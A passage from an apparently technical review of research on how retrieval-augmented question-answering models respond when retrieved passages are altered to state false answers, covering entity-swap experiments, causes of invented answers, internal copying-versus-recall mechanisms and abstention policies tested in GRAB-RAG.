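Chen and colleagues objected that a reader trained on a single passage isn't realistic, because real systems retrieve many. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader built on a 770-million-parameter T5, with 100 passages per question. Fusion-in-Decoder processes the question with each passage separately, then draws on all the passages at once to write its answer. For comparison, they tested the original RAG system of Lewis and colleagues with five passages per question.

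They began with unaltered search results and counted the answers whose words did not appear in any retrieved passage.

| System and questions | Absent answers, all questions | When a passage had the correct answer | When no passage had it | Share of absent answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, Natural Questions | 3.4% | 1.7% | 17.1% | 12.4% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, TriviaQA | 6.2% | 2.9% | 30.4% | 25.6% |
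| RAG, Natural Questions | 20.2% | 7.0% | 42.1% | 9.6% |

About 3.0% of Fusion-in-Decoder's answers on Natural Questions were wrong and absent from the text, as were about 4.6% of its answers on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. For RAG, the figure is about 18%. These figures probably overestimate hallucinated answers, because the researchers matched exact words.

In all three rows, the system gave answers absent from its passages much more often when the search had missed the correct answer. On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder was ten times as likely to do so. Some of the difference between the two systems may come from the number of passages, since a wrong answer is more likely to appear somewhere in 100 passages than in five.

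Chen and colleagues then repeated the same-type swap on questions that the reader had answered correctly, replacing the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. The last column below is 100% minus the percentages for the original and planted answers.

| Passages per question, in training and test | Memorisation ratio | Original answer | Planted answer | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
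| 1 | 14.1% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% |

The single-passage reader gave the original answer less often than in the 2021 experiment (10.1% against 17%), perhaps partly because the two studies used different versions of Natural Questions. With more passages, readers almost never gave the original answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that a reader relies mostly on its passages when the search system used in its training usually finds the answer. The results for the original answer support that conclusion, but between 29% and 49% of the answers were neither original nor planted, and the paper doesn't break them down. On TriviaQA with 100 passages, that share was 42.5%.

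The 47.5% from the earlier hand check shouldn't be applied to these leftovers, because on average only about 17 of the 100 passages mentioned the answer, and the other 83 offered plenty of other names to copy. Copying seems to have been common. The reader trained on 50 passages had a leftover share of 17.7% when given just one altered passage, against 48.5% when it read 50. (The two figures come from slightly different questions, because each test kept only those the reader had answered correctly beforehand.) If most of the leftovers had been inventions, it's hard to see why extra passages would have increased them so much. Many were probably misreadings, and others may have been variants of the planted answer that exact matching rejected.

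More plausible replacements did not reliably reduce the share of leftover answers. Random same-type swaps can produce strange passages, such as one that named "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team the Lions played at Thanksgiving. Chen and colleagues therefore tried replacements that were real answers to the question under another reading or at another date. With answers from another reading, the leftover share barely changed, from 32% to 31% on 448 questions. With answers from another date, it fell from 56% to 27%, but on only about 50 questions. These results give at best weak support to the idea that implausible replacements cause the leftover answers.

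### When only some passages are false

To study mixed evidence, Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. Fusion-in-Decoder then gave the original answer 52% of the time on Natural Questions and the planted one 25% of the time. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's memory decides between the two answers when the evidence is evenly split. About a quarter of the answers were again neither the original nor the planted one.

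The reader depended heavily on a few passages. Altering the highest-ranked quarter of passages changed the reader's answer in about 30% of cases, while altering a random quarter changed it in 8%. When the researchers altered every passage except the three that the reader gave the most weight, it still gave the original answer 69% of the time.

Confidence was a poor warning of such conflicts. The probability that the reader model assigned to the correct answer fell in about 50% of Natural Questions cases when half the passages were altered, and in only 52% when all of them were. This is less encouraging than the 2021 comparison, but that comparison measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, not in the correct one.

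### Negated and uncertain sentences

Chen and colleagues also edited passages to remove the support for an answer without adding support for another. In one example, the question is when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the original passage says that the 1995 Bills won it. In the edited versions, the 1995 Bills "did not win", "might win", "will win" or "lost". A program found the main verb of each sentence containing the answer. It changed the verb by rule for the first three kinds of edit, and a language model filled in a new verb for the fourth.

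The reader mostly ignored the changes. The figures below cover questions where the program had edited every sentence containing the answer.

| Edit | Original answer, 1 passage | Original answer, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Negated | 74.7% | 71.3% |
| Made uncertain | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| Moved to the future | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Verb replaced | 87.0% | 84.7% |

Chen and colleagues count "1995" as a failure after these edits because the passage no longer supports it. But "1995" is still the correct answer and still appears in the edited passage, so the reader may simply have copied it. Hallucinated answers were at most about 29% of the total after negation with 100 passages, and at most 13–16% after the other edits. The real figures are probably much lower, since these upper limits also include misreadings and reworded answers. The 100-passage results cover only about 15% of the questions the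 reader originally got right, because the program couldn't edit sentences whose main word wasn't a verb.

### How later researchers used the swap, and what they criticised

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues applied the same-type swap to the largest T5 in *DisentQA* (2022). After training on ordinary passages, the model gave the planted answer to 66.8% of 1,365 questions. The other third is even harder to interpret than the leftover answers above, because the researchers kept the questions that the model got wrong with the intact passage, about 21% of the total.

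Neeman and colleagues also read 73 errors that a differently trained version of the model made on unaltered passages, all on questions that the ordinary version had answered correctly. In 12 of them (16%), the model's answer was absent from the passage, and in 33 it was a wrong answer copied from the passage. The 2021 hand check found a much higher share of absent answers, 47.5%, after same-type swaps. The comparison is loose because the models and the choice of errors differ, but it fits the evidence from aliases that planting a falsehood makes invented answers a larger share of the errors.

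By 2024, entity substitution was the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge, according to Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*. Researchers still use it. *CoCoA* (2025), which proposes a way of handling knowledge conflicts, and *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) both used NQ-Swap, a set of 4,000 altered items. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses entity substitution to produce training data.

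The main criticism is that swaps damage the text. Shaier and colleagues note that a substitution can make a passage ungrammatical, which can lower performance for reasons unrelated to the conflict. *Faithfulness-QA* also reports that its program doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations, so if a woman's name replaces a man's, the next sentence may still call her "he".

Xie and colleagues argue that the surrounding details can also reveal the original answer. In their example, a swap produces a sentence in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." When they had a model write a coherent passage supporting a false answer, the chatbots they tested mostly accepted it. The 17% estimate may therefore reflect how models handle self-contradictory text as well as false text. A smoothly written false passage might produce more echoes and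 fewer hallucinated answers, but multiple-choice questions can test only for echoes.

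## Why the model gives a wrong answer that the passage does not contain

If a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan, the answer "Taiwan" comes from the passage and the answer "Germany" comes from memory. The answer "Spain" is harder to explain. Some answers like it are probably false memories that the model would have repeated without any passage. Others appear only when the model is given the passage. Research suggests five possible causes for these, and several could affect the same answer.

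Most experiments on these causes measured how often a model followed the passage and how often it followed its memory, but few measured how often its answer came from neither.

| Possible cause | What researchers changed to test it | Did they count answers absent from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The planted answer is implausible | How believable the false statement was | Yes, in small samples |
| Any text in the prompt suppresses memory | Whether the prompt had text, and of what kind | Only loosely, without giving a rate |
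| Copying competes with recall inside the network | The strength of individual parts of the network | No |
| The text makes the question seem answerable | Whether the text stated a fact or only a possibility | No |
| Small changes in wording cause errors | The wording around the question, or the name used for the answer | Yes, in one small sample |

Researchers can show that something causes wrong answers by deliberately changing it. Some of the evidence about the inside of the network is only correlational, meaning they saw two things occur together without changing either.

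### Can the model read the passage?

Perhaps the model is bad at reading the passage. This is hard to test with real facts, because the model can answer from memory without reading if the passage is true, and if the passage is false, a wrong answer may come from the conflict between the passage and the model's memory rather than from poor reading.

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, avoided both problems by inventing facts. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly and paired each with a true, a false and an invented passage, all very short. For example, the true passage said that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, and the false one said that she fought for immigrants' rights. The invented one was about "the Zogloxians", a made-up name that no model could have memorised anything about.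 It said that they fought for women's rights, and its question asked about them instead of Wollstonecraft.

All the models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, scored almost perfectly on the true and the invented passages. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with one of its two prompts, scored below 70% on the false passages because they often gave the memorised answer or declined to answer. Both models could read the sentences, so most of their errors came from the conflict with memory.

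This rules out poor reading only for short, plain statements. A model may still misread a long or damaged passage. Also, the errors that Basmov and colleagues describe on the false passages are overrides and abstentions, so their test shows that conflict disrupts answers but not that it causes models to invent them.

### An implausible planted answer

A planted answer may be so implausible that the model gives it a low probability even though the passage states it. The altered passage may also make the memorised answer less probable, because the passage no longer mentions that answer and contradicts it. If both probabilities are low enough, a third answer can become the most probable.

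Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested how much a passage's plausibility matters. They found out what each model believed by asking the same question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For instance, a model might believe that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one would be that a dance party did.

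When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. Absurd contradictions lowered its accuracy much less than plausible ones did, but still by 17 points. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge.

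Both results fit the explanation above, since an absurd passage made the planted answer less likely and the memorised one somewhat less likely too. The comparison between plausible and absurd passages is imperfect, however, because they may differ in style as well as plausibility. The plausible passages were existing texts that supported another accepted answer, while GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the absurd ones. The models chose from four options, and the accuracy figures don't show how often they picked one that neither the passage nor their memory supported.

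The evidence on absent answers comes from the hand check by Longpre and colleagues, in which invented answers made up a larger share of the leftover answers when the replacement was more absurd. Because the researchers chose the replacements, this is experimental evidence that the kind of replacement matters, but it doesn't show that implausibility is the reason. Replacing a person with a date also tends to break the sentence's grammar, which could by itself cause a model to make errors.

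Models repeat a false claim more often when the passage makes it plausible, so fewer of their answers can be invented. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and compared the results with those from fluent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same kind of false claim. Every model gave the planted answer more often with the fluent passages. Qwen3-Base 8B, for example, went from 39% to 97%. With these passages, 27 of the 31 models gave the planted answer at least 90% of the time, so overrides, abstentions and inventions together made up at most 10% of their answers.

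Repetition may explain part of this effect, because a passage that elaborates a claim is likely to restate it, even though restating a claim doesn't make it more plausible. When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the false sentence twice, without elaboration, every model in the Pythia family (a set of small open models) preferred the planted answer to the memorised one 85–97% of the time.

### Text that suppresses memory

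Adding a passage to a question may be enough to stop a model from giving the memorised answer it would otherwise give, even if the passage doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. The model searches the passage for an answer, finds none it can use, and doesn't go back to the memorised one.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested six models on facts that each model had shown it could recall. They then added text that conflicted with the fact, was unrelated to it, or supplied the other information needed to answer the question. One question of this last kind is about the shape of the planet where "Z-man" was born. The text states that Z-man was born on Earth, and the model has to recall that Earth is spherical. All the questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as one option.

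Helpful text often made the model's answers worse. On biology questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time without any text and 63% of the time when the text supplied the missing half of the information. Cheng and colleagues read 200 of the cases that this model got right without the text and wrong with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer choices, and even wrote that it had too little information.

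Irrelevant text had a similar effect. On one set of factual questions, five of the six models wrongly chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time, while the sixth, OpenAI's o1, did so 6% of the time. When the researchers told the models to write down facts from memory before answering, the rate fell below 5% for all six. The models therefore still had the facts in memory but had failed to use them.

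This is causal evidence that text suppresses memory, but the researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly at first. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case accuracy would fall somewhat on a second attempt even if nothing changed. The size of the effect also varies by subject. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites this study for the claim that models disregard the trained answer in over 60% of cases across three kinds of knowledge, but Cheng and colleagues give that figure for scientific knowledge only.

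Suppression alone can't explain an invented answer like "Spain". In these tests, many of the correct answers that the models lost became "unknown", and the models could not write their own answers. To invent an answer, a model would have to lose access to the right one and also not decline to answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues come closer to testing this because they let models write freely. They inserted a paragraph of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false sentence about a capital and the question. For each prompt, they first checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the planted answer or the memorised one. For Pythia 2.8B, the paragraph raised the share of prompts on which the planted answer was more probable from 29% to 93%. It lowered that share by 28 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. Irrelevant text can therefore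 weaken the influence of either the planted sentence or the memorised answer, depending on the model.

When the models wrote their own answers, some gave a third answer, neither the correct capital nor the planted one, and the researchers report that this became more likely when the prompt contained extra text. The paragraph on plant cells names no countries or capitals, so a wrong capital other than the planted one would have to come from memory or invention. This is the most direct evidence that irrelevant text can lead to wrong answers that the prompt does not contain, but the researchers mention it only to explain why their two scoring methods disagree. They give no rate, and the answers they count as "third" can include ones cut off after ten tokens or an opening remark before the answer. In other tests, the added text listed the capitals of other countries, so a third answer could have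 been a misreading.

### Copying and recall inside the network

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, and after the last layer the model converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. Two kinds of components make these additions. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and some mainly copy words. Feed-forward networks seem to store much of what the model has memorised. With the altered war passage, a copying head might add support for "Taiwan" while a feed-forward network adds support for "Germany".

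Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured both contributions in Llama 2 7B. They used responses in which human annotators had marked statements that the supplied passage contradicted or didn't support. For each attention head, they took the 10% of passage tokens that the head attended to most and calculated how similar these were in meaning to the token the model was writing. For each feed-forward network, they calculated how much it changed the model's predicted next token:

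knowledge score = JSD(prediction before the network, prediction after it)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher scores in supported responses than in hallucinated ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher scores in hallucinated responses. The heads whose scores were most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads. In many cases the heads attended to the right words, but the model lost the information before it finished writing. These results are correlational.

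To test for a causal link, the researchers then added noise to the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward networks. This changed the probability of supported responses much more than doing the same to other components did. The test shows that these components affect how well a model keeps to its passage, but not that they caused any particular hallucination.

The two measurements can also serve as a detector:

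hallucination score = α × (knowledge scores) − β × (copying scores)

Here α and β are positive weights fitted to examples. Across three Llama models, the score ranked a hallucinated response above a supported one 73–82% of the time on the main test set, compared with 50% by chance.

The passages in this study were accurate, so its results have limited bearing on corrupted ones. If a passage names Taiwan, stronger copying should produce more echoes, and stronger recall should produce more overrides. Neither obviously leads to "Spain". *Three Regimes* also cites the *ReDeEP* mechanism to explain why text suppresses memory, but Sun and colleagues found that hallucinated responses relied too heavily on memory, which is nearly the opposite.

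### One component can do both jobs

Dividing the network into copying parts and recalling parts is too simple. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off components of a small Gemma model one at a time and measured the probability of the memorised answer. Their prompts contained no false statement, one false sentence, or a coherent false paragraph.

Switching off almost any component made the memorised answer less probable when the prompt had no false statement, and more probable when the prompt had a false paragraph. So the components that helped recall a fact also helped promote the falsehood when the paragraph was present. Only one of the model's 26 feed-forward modules made the memorised answer more probable in all three situations when it was switched off.

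The effect of an individual head can also reverse. Switching off one head raised the probability of the planted answer by 0.13 after a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 after a false paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effect after a single false sentence reversed in this way.

Changes to several heads can also offset each other. The memorised answer had a probability of 0.03 after a false paragraph. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Switching off an early head changes the input to later heads, so they may behave differently.

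Li and colleagues used these results to build JuICE, a method that runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them back in. After false paragraphs, Gemma answered correctly 0.2% of the time without JuICE and 73.4% with it, averaged over six kinds of facts. With no false statement, it scored 78.1%. The model therefore still had the memorised facts, but the convincing false paragraphs had kept it from using them.

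The researchers also proved a result about a simplified network with two layers. It has learned to recall stored facts and to copy a word that followed an earlier use of the same cue. When a prompt calls for both, the network gives the memorised answer if

e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

and otherwise gives the copied one. C₂ and C₁ measure how strongly attention picks out the cue for the stored fact and the word to copy, and C₄ and C₃ measure how strongly the network then promotes each answer. More training on a fact should strengthen its side of the inequality. The simplified network always gives one of the two answers, so it can explain echoes and overrides but not inventions. The experiments on Gemma also tracked only these two answers.

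Other studies locate the competition between answers late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the running list of numbers into predictions after every layer, and found that the planted and memorised answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Pham (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts within a model's own memory, such as two inconsistent facts about the same person, and found that they often arise and are resolved in the final layers. Pham found no single mechanism that handles them all, and changes to the network worked much less well on real conflicts than on artificial ones. If a model has memorised several competing answers, the passage could weaken the strongest one enough that the model gives another of them, though neither study tested this.

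### How two sources could produce a third answer

The way a model combines its two sources could itself lead it to give a third answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose the third answer is "Japan". This is wrong, because Japan was on the same side as the United States in the First World War, but the answer has some connection with both sources. The United States fought Japan in the Second World War, and Japan is close to Taiwan.

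| Answer | Probability from memory | Probability from the passage | Ordinary average | Normalised geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (original) | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Taiwan (planted) | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Japan (third) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

An ordinary average ranks Japan last. A geometric mean multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, which gives 0.028 for Germany, 0.028 for Taiwan and 0.15 for Japan. Dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1, gives Japan about 0.73. Japan comes first because each source gives the other's top answer a probability near zero, and neither gives Japan one that low.

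The table leaves out the 4.9% that each source gives to all other answers. Including it could lower Japan's share to as low as 0.59. If the two sources are combined in a geometric mean with unequal weights, Japan still stays ahead as long as the passage has between about 25% and 75% of the weight.

The geometric mean is probably closer to how a network behaves, because the network's components add their contributions before the model converts the total into probabilities, and adding at that stage amounts to multiplying probabilities. Context-aware decoding, a method for making models follow a passage, also combines the two sets of probabilities by multiplication and division. But real models don't keep two separate lists, and the results on Gemma show that the same component can support either source. To test the idea, researchers could record a model's probabilities for many answers with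 no passage, with the original passage and with the altered one. If the idea is right, invented answers should often have had moderate support from both sources.

A model could also build a wrong name one token at a time from two sources, the passage and its training. In the altered passage about the gates of heaven, Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50 as the first word and "Saint" 0.40. Once it has written "Mary", the religious subject of the question may make "Magdalene" more probable than "Quant", say 0.60 against 0.35. A model that always takes the most probable next word will then write "Mary Magdalene", which is wrong and absent from the passage.

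The whole name has a probability of only 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. If "Peter" follows "Saint" 95% of the time, "Saint Peter" has a probability of 0.38, so choosing the more probable first word would have led the model to the less probable name. The quiz system of Lewis and colleagues shifted from a document to memory partway through a book title. This shows that a model can switch sources within an answer, but the system finished the title correctly, so it isn't evidence that switching produces wrong names. The layer-by-layer measurements of Fouilhé and colleagues covered only the first token of each answer, so they couldn't detect a name that starts in one source and ends in another.

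### Text that makes a question seem answerable

A model that has no good answer could decline to give one, but it may guess because the passage is on the right subject and seems likely to contain the answer. Joren and colleagues found that models decline less often when given a passage with too little information to answer the question than when given no passage.

Training and testing may encourage such guesses. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining earns. A model trained to do well under this rule should learn to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, the same guess would earn −0.8 points on average, and declining would be better. Epoch AI's test without passages fits this argument, since models almost stopped declining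 when told that a wrong guess carried no penalty.

Basmov and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer a question when the passage doesn't contain the answer. They changed plain statements such as "Zorg is a stew" into negative ("Zorg is not a stew"), uncertain ("Zorg could have been a stew") and conditional ones ("If Zorg were a stew"). It is impossible to tell from any of these what Zorg is, so a model asked "What is Zorg?" should decline. The models handled plain negation well but often answered when the statement was uncertain or conditional.

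When the researchers used hypothetical statements about real things, even models that had answered in line with plain false statements often answered from memory instead. The subject and the question stayed the same while the form of the statement changed, so this is causal evidence that a hypothetical statement can lead a model to give an answer that the text doesn't support. It isn't evidence about answers absent from the text, because the obvious wrong answer to "What is Zorg?" is "a stew", which is in the text. The evidence is also limited to models from 2023.

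In contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that irrelevant text made most of their models choose "unknown" far more often. The format may explain the difference, because their models were given "unknown" as an option, whereas a model that writes its own answer has to decline without that prompt. The relevance of the text may also matter, because a passage about the American declaration of war seems more likely to contain the answer than one about plant cells. No experiment described here varied both the relevance of the text and the ease of declining, then counted invented answers.

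### Small changes in wording

Finally, the wrong answer may come partly from the change to the passage rather than from the false statement itself. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, even when the model knows the fact.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied high-confidence errors of this kind in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and put a short introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a general knowledge test, and the introduction contains a few spelling mistakes. Neither introduction contains false information about the question, and the models received no passage.

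The models then got some of the questions wrong. The researchers counted an error as confident if its confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors they plotted were above this threshold. For Mistral 7B with the child's introduction, about 20% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so the instruction training seems to have made confidence a worse guide to whether an answer is right.

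The confident errors that Mistral made on TriviaQA with the two introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of its errors, so chance doesn't explain them. (The overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.) Certain questions therefore seem vulnerable to many changes in wording. Simhi and colleagues also discarded 10–45% of the apparent errors in case they were correct answers worded differently, so they probably undercounted the errors.

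The introductions caused the errors, since the model had answered the same questions correctly without them. The experiment doesn't show whether a corrupted passage has the same effect. The evidence is stronger that wording affects whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false sentence about a capital and changed only the words that followed it. Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital to the planted one 0% of the time after the usual question, but 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". If a few words can reverse the preference, other wordings should make the two answers about equally likely, and in that case the geometric mean in the illustration favours a third answer.

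Of the tests that made a harmless change to the passage, only the alias swaps of Longpre and colleagues separated inventions from other errors. A few inventions appeared even though these swaps introduce no falsehood. But inventions made up a much larger share of the leftover answers after false replacements, so the change in wording probably doesn't account for most inventions.

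## What instruction-tuned models answer when a passage states a falsehood

The early swap experiments tested models that researchers had trained only to write short answers from a passage. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests in ordinary language. An instruction-tuned model can decline to answer, and a user can tell it how much to rely on the passage. Refusals and user instructions both affect how many hallucinated answers the model gives.

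Setiawan used a test called GRAB-RAG to count the kinds of answers three small open instruction-tuned models give when a passage states a falsehood. The models are Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### One altered passage among five

Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, and asked the same questions with different sets of five passages.

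| Condition | The five passages | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All support the correct answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three support it, two don't contain it | Answer |
| Missing | None contains it | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered passage, four without the answer | Abstain |

The passages without the answer ranked highly in the search, so they were usually on a related subject. A program made the misleading passages by replacing the answer with another name of the same type, moving a year by 10 to 30 years, or changing a number by 10–30%. For example, in a passage about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer.

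The program found a clean replacement for 532 questions, 202 from Natural Questions and 330 from HotpotQA. Setiawan checked 200 of the altered passages by hand and found that 59% read naturally, while 28% were awkward or kept a clue to the original, such as "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)" in place of the National Broadcasting Company. The other 13% were broken; in one of them, Samuel Adams Brewery was the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia.

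Each model answered the 532 questions under five policies:

1. Plain instruction: answer using only the passages.
2. Abstention instruction: the same, but abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
3. Reasoning first: work out step by step whether the passages contain enough information, then decide.
4. Memory check: answer under the abstention instruction, answer again without passages, and abstain if the two answers differ.
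5. Contradiction check: the same two answers, but a separate entailment model looks for any passage that contradicts the closed-book answer, and the system abstains if it finds one.

Both checks keep the first answer when the model has no confident closed-book answer. Testing three models under five policies on 532 questions gives 7,980 trials with misleading passages.

### What the models answered

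The altered passage made the models answer. Under the abstention instruction, they answered at most 1% of these questions when the evidence was missing. When one of the five passages was altered, they answered 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and dataset.

Over all five policies, the models answered in 2,350 of the 7,980 trials. Of those answers, 59.6% were echoes, 4.3% were overrides and 36.2% fell into the category that Setiawan calls hallucination, which holds every other answer. As a share of all trials, that category is:

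0.362 × 2,350 / 7,980 ≈ 0.107

So it makes up about 11% of trials. This figure averages over very different policies, two of which are meant to make the system abstain more. The shares below are based on the number of answers of each kind, recovered from the published percentages for each model, dataset and policy (some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding).

| Policy | Echo | Override | Every other answer | Abstained |
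|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 31% | 2% | 20% | 47% |
| Abstention instruction | 23% | 1% | 12% | 64% |
| Reasoning first | 21% | 1% | 11% | 67% |
| Memory check | 6% | 1% | 5% | 88% |
| Contradiction check | 7% | 1% | 5% | 87% |
| All five | 18% | 1% | 11% | 71% |

The plain instruction is the closest match to the older swap experiments, and there the figure is 20%.

### How much of the leftover group is hallucinated

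The category behind the 11% and 20% figures also includes names copied from the other passages and reworded answers, so neither figure is a rate of hallucinated answers. Setiawan doesn't report checking these answers by hand.

Strict matching probably accounts for some of the answers counted as hallucinated. With the plain instruction and supportive passages, which contained no planted falsehood, only 56.9% of answers exactly matched a reference answer. Even on the 532 questions, which were easier than the rest, the models matched the reference only 53–73% of the time. Many of the mismatches were probably near misses, since 134 of a group of 205 mismatched answers from supportive passages shared at least one word with the reference. The comparison with falsified passages isn't exact, because a long answer that contains the planted name still counts as an echo.

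Wrong memories probably also contribute to the hallucinated answers. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly, and the best result was 32.7%, for Llama on Natural Questions. This low accuracy helps explain why overrides were so rare. It also means that a model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would usually have been wrong.

The memory check removes an answer given under the abstention instruction only if the model's closed-book answer, given without passages, was confident and different. Of the 197 leftover answers, the check removed 118 (60%) and kept 79. Because the removed answers differed from the closed-book ones, at most about 40% of the leftover answers were wrong memories that the model repeated, or slightly more if the check treated some rewordings as different answers.

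So most of the leftover answers appeared only when the model had the passages. They could be inventions or misreadings, and the published figures don't show which. In the 2021 hand check, about half of the leftover answers after same-type swaps were absent from the passage. Applying that share here would be a guess, because the models in that check had one passage to copy from and these had five.

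### Why echoes were rarer on HotpotQA

The models behaved quite differently on the two sets of questions. The figures below combine all models and policies.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% of trials | 82% of trials |
| Echoes | 68% of answers, 32% of trials | 47% of answers, 9% of trials |
| Every other wrong answer | 29% of answers, 14% of trials | 47% of answers, 9% of trials |

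Leftover answers made up a larger share of the answers on HotpotQA but a smaller share of the trials, because the models abstained much more often. Someone who saw only the shares of answers would wrongly conclude that HotpotQA produced more leftover answers.

Setiawan suggests that the structure of the questions explains the difference. If Australia replaces Pakistan as the winner of a cricket final, the passage is still believable. A HotpotQA question links several facts, and a replaced name often conflicts with one of the others, so the model may detect the conflict. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis. Broken replacements were somewhat more common on HotpotQA (16% against 10%), but excluding them hardly changed how often the models answered.

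A missing passage may be a simpler explanation. HotpotQA questions have two supporting passages, but the misleading set consists of one altered passage and four that the search system supplied from outside the supporting pair. The second supporting passage therefore seems to be missing, so a model that relied on the altered passage could still lack a fact it needed. That alone would cause more abstentions and fewer echoes, and some of the models that did answer may have guessed the missing fact.

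### What each policy costs

A system that always abstains would never repeat a falsehood, so the policies also need testing on good passages. The first column below differs from the pooled shares above because Setiawan averaged the results over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Correct answers lost, supportive passages |
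|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only the questions that a model got right under the abstention instruction, which means this instruction automatically scores zero there. However, compared with the plain instruction, it turned 378 answers on supportive passages into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

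Having the model reason before answering helped little, probably because the reasoning step checks whether the passages contain enough information. A misleading passage contains enough information, but it is false.

The memory check cut the answer rate on misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers on supportive passages, because the models' closed-book answers were so often wrong that they contradicted good passages too. Setiawan confirmed this for Llama on Natural Questions by having the check use the true answer instead of the model's closed-book answer. The loss of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading passages changed little (7.4% to 6.9%). A real system wouldn't have the true answer. With degraded passages, the check still discarded 58.3% of correct answers, perhaps because the entailment model treated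 irrelevant passages as contradictions.

The memory check removed 73% of the echoes but only 60% of the leftover wrong answers, so the leftover group grew from 34% of the answers to 41% of those that remained. The check had almost no effect for Phi on HotpotQA, because Phi declined to answer 95% of those questions when asked without passages, so there was no answer to compare.

### Stronger models and a single false sentence

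The models in GRAB-RAG are far weaker than the best current ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. Each model received one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, followed by a question. The test had 450 questions and gave no instructions about which source to trust.

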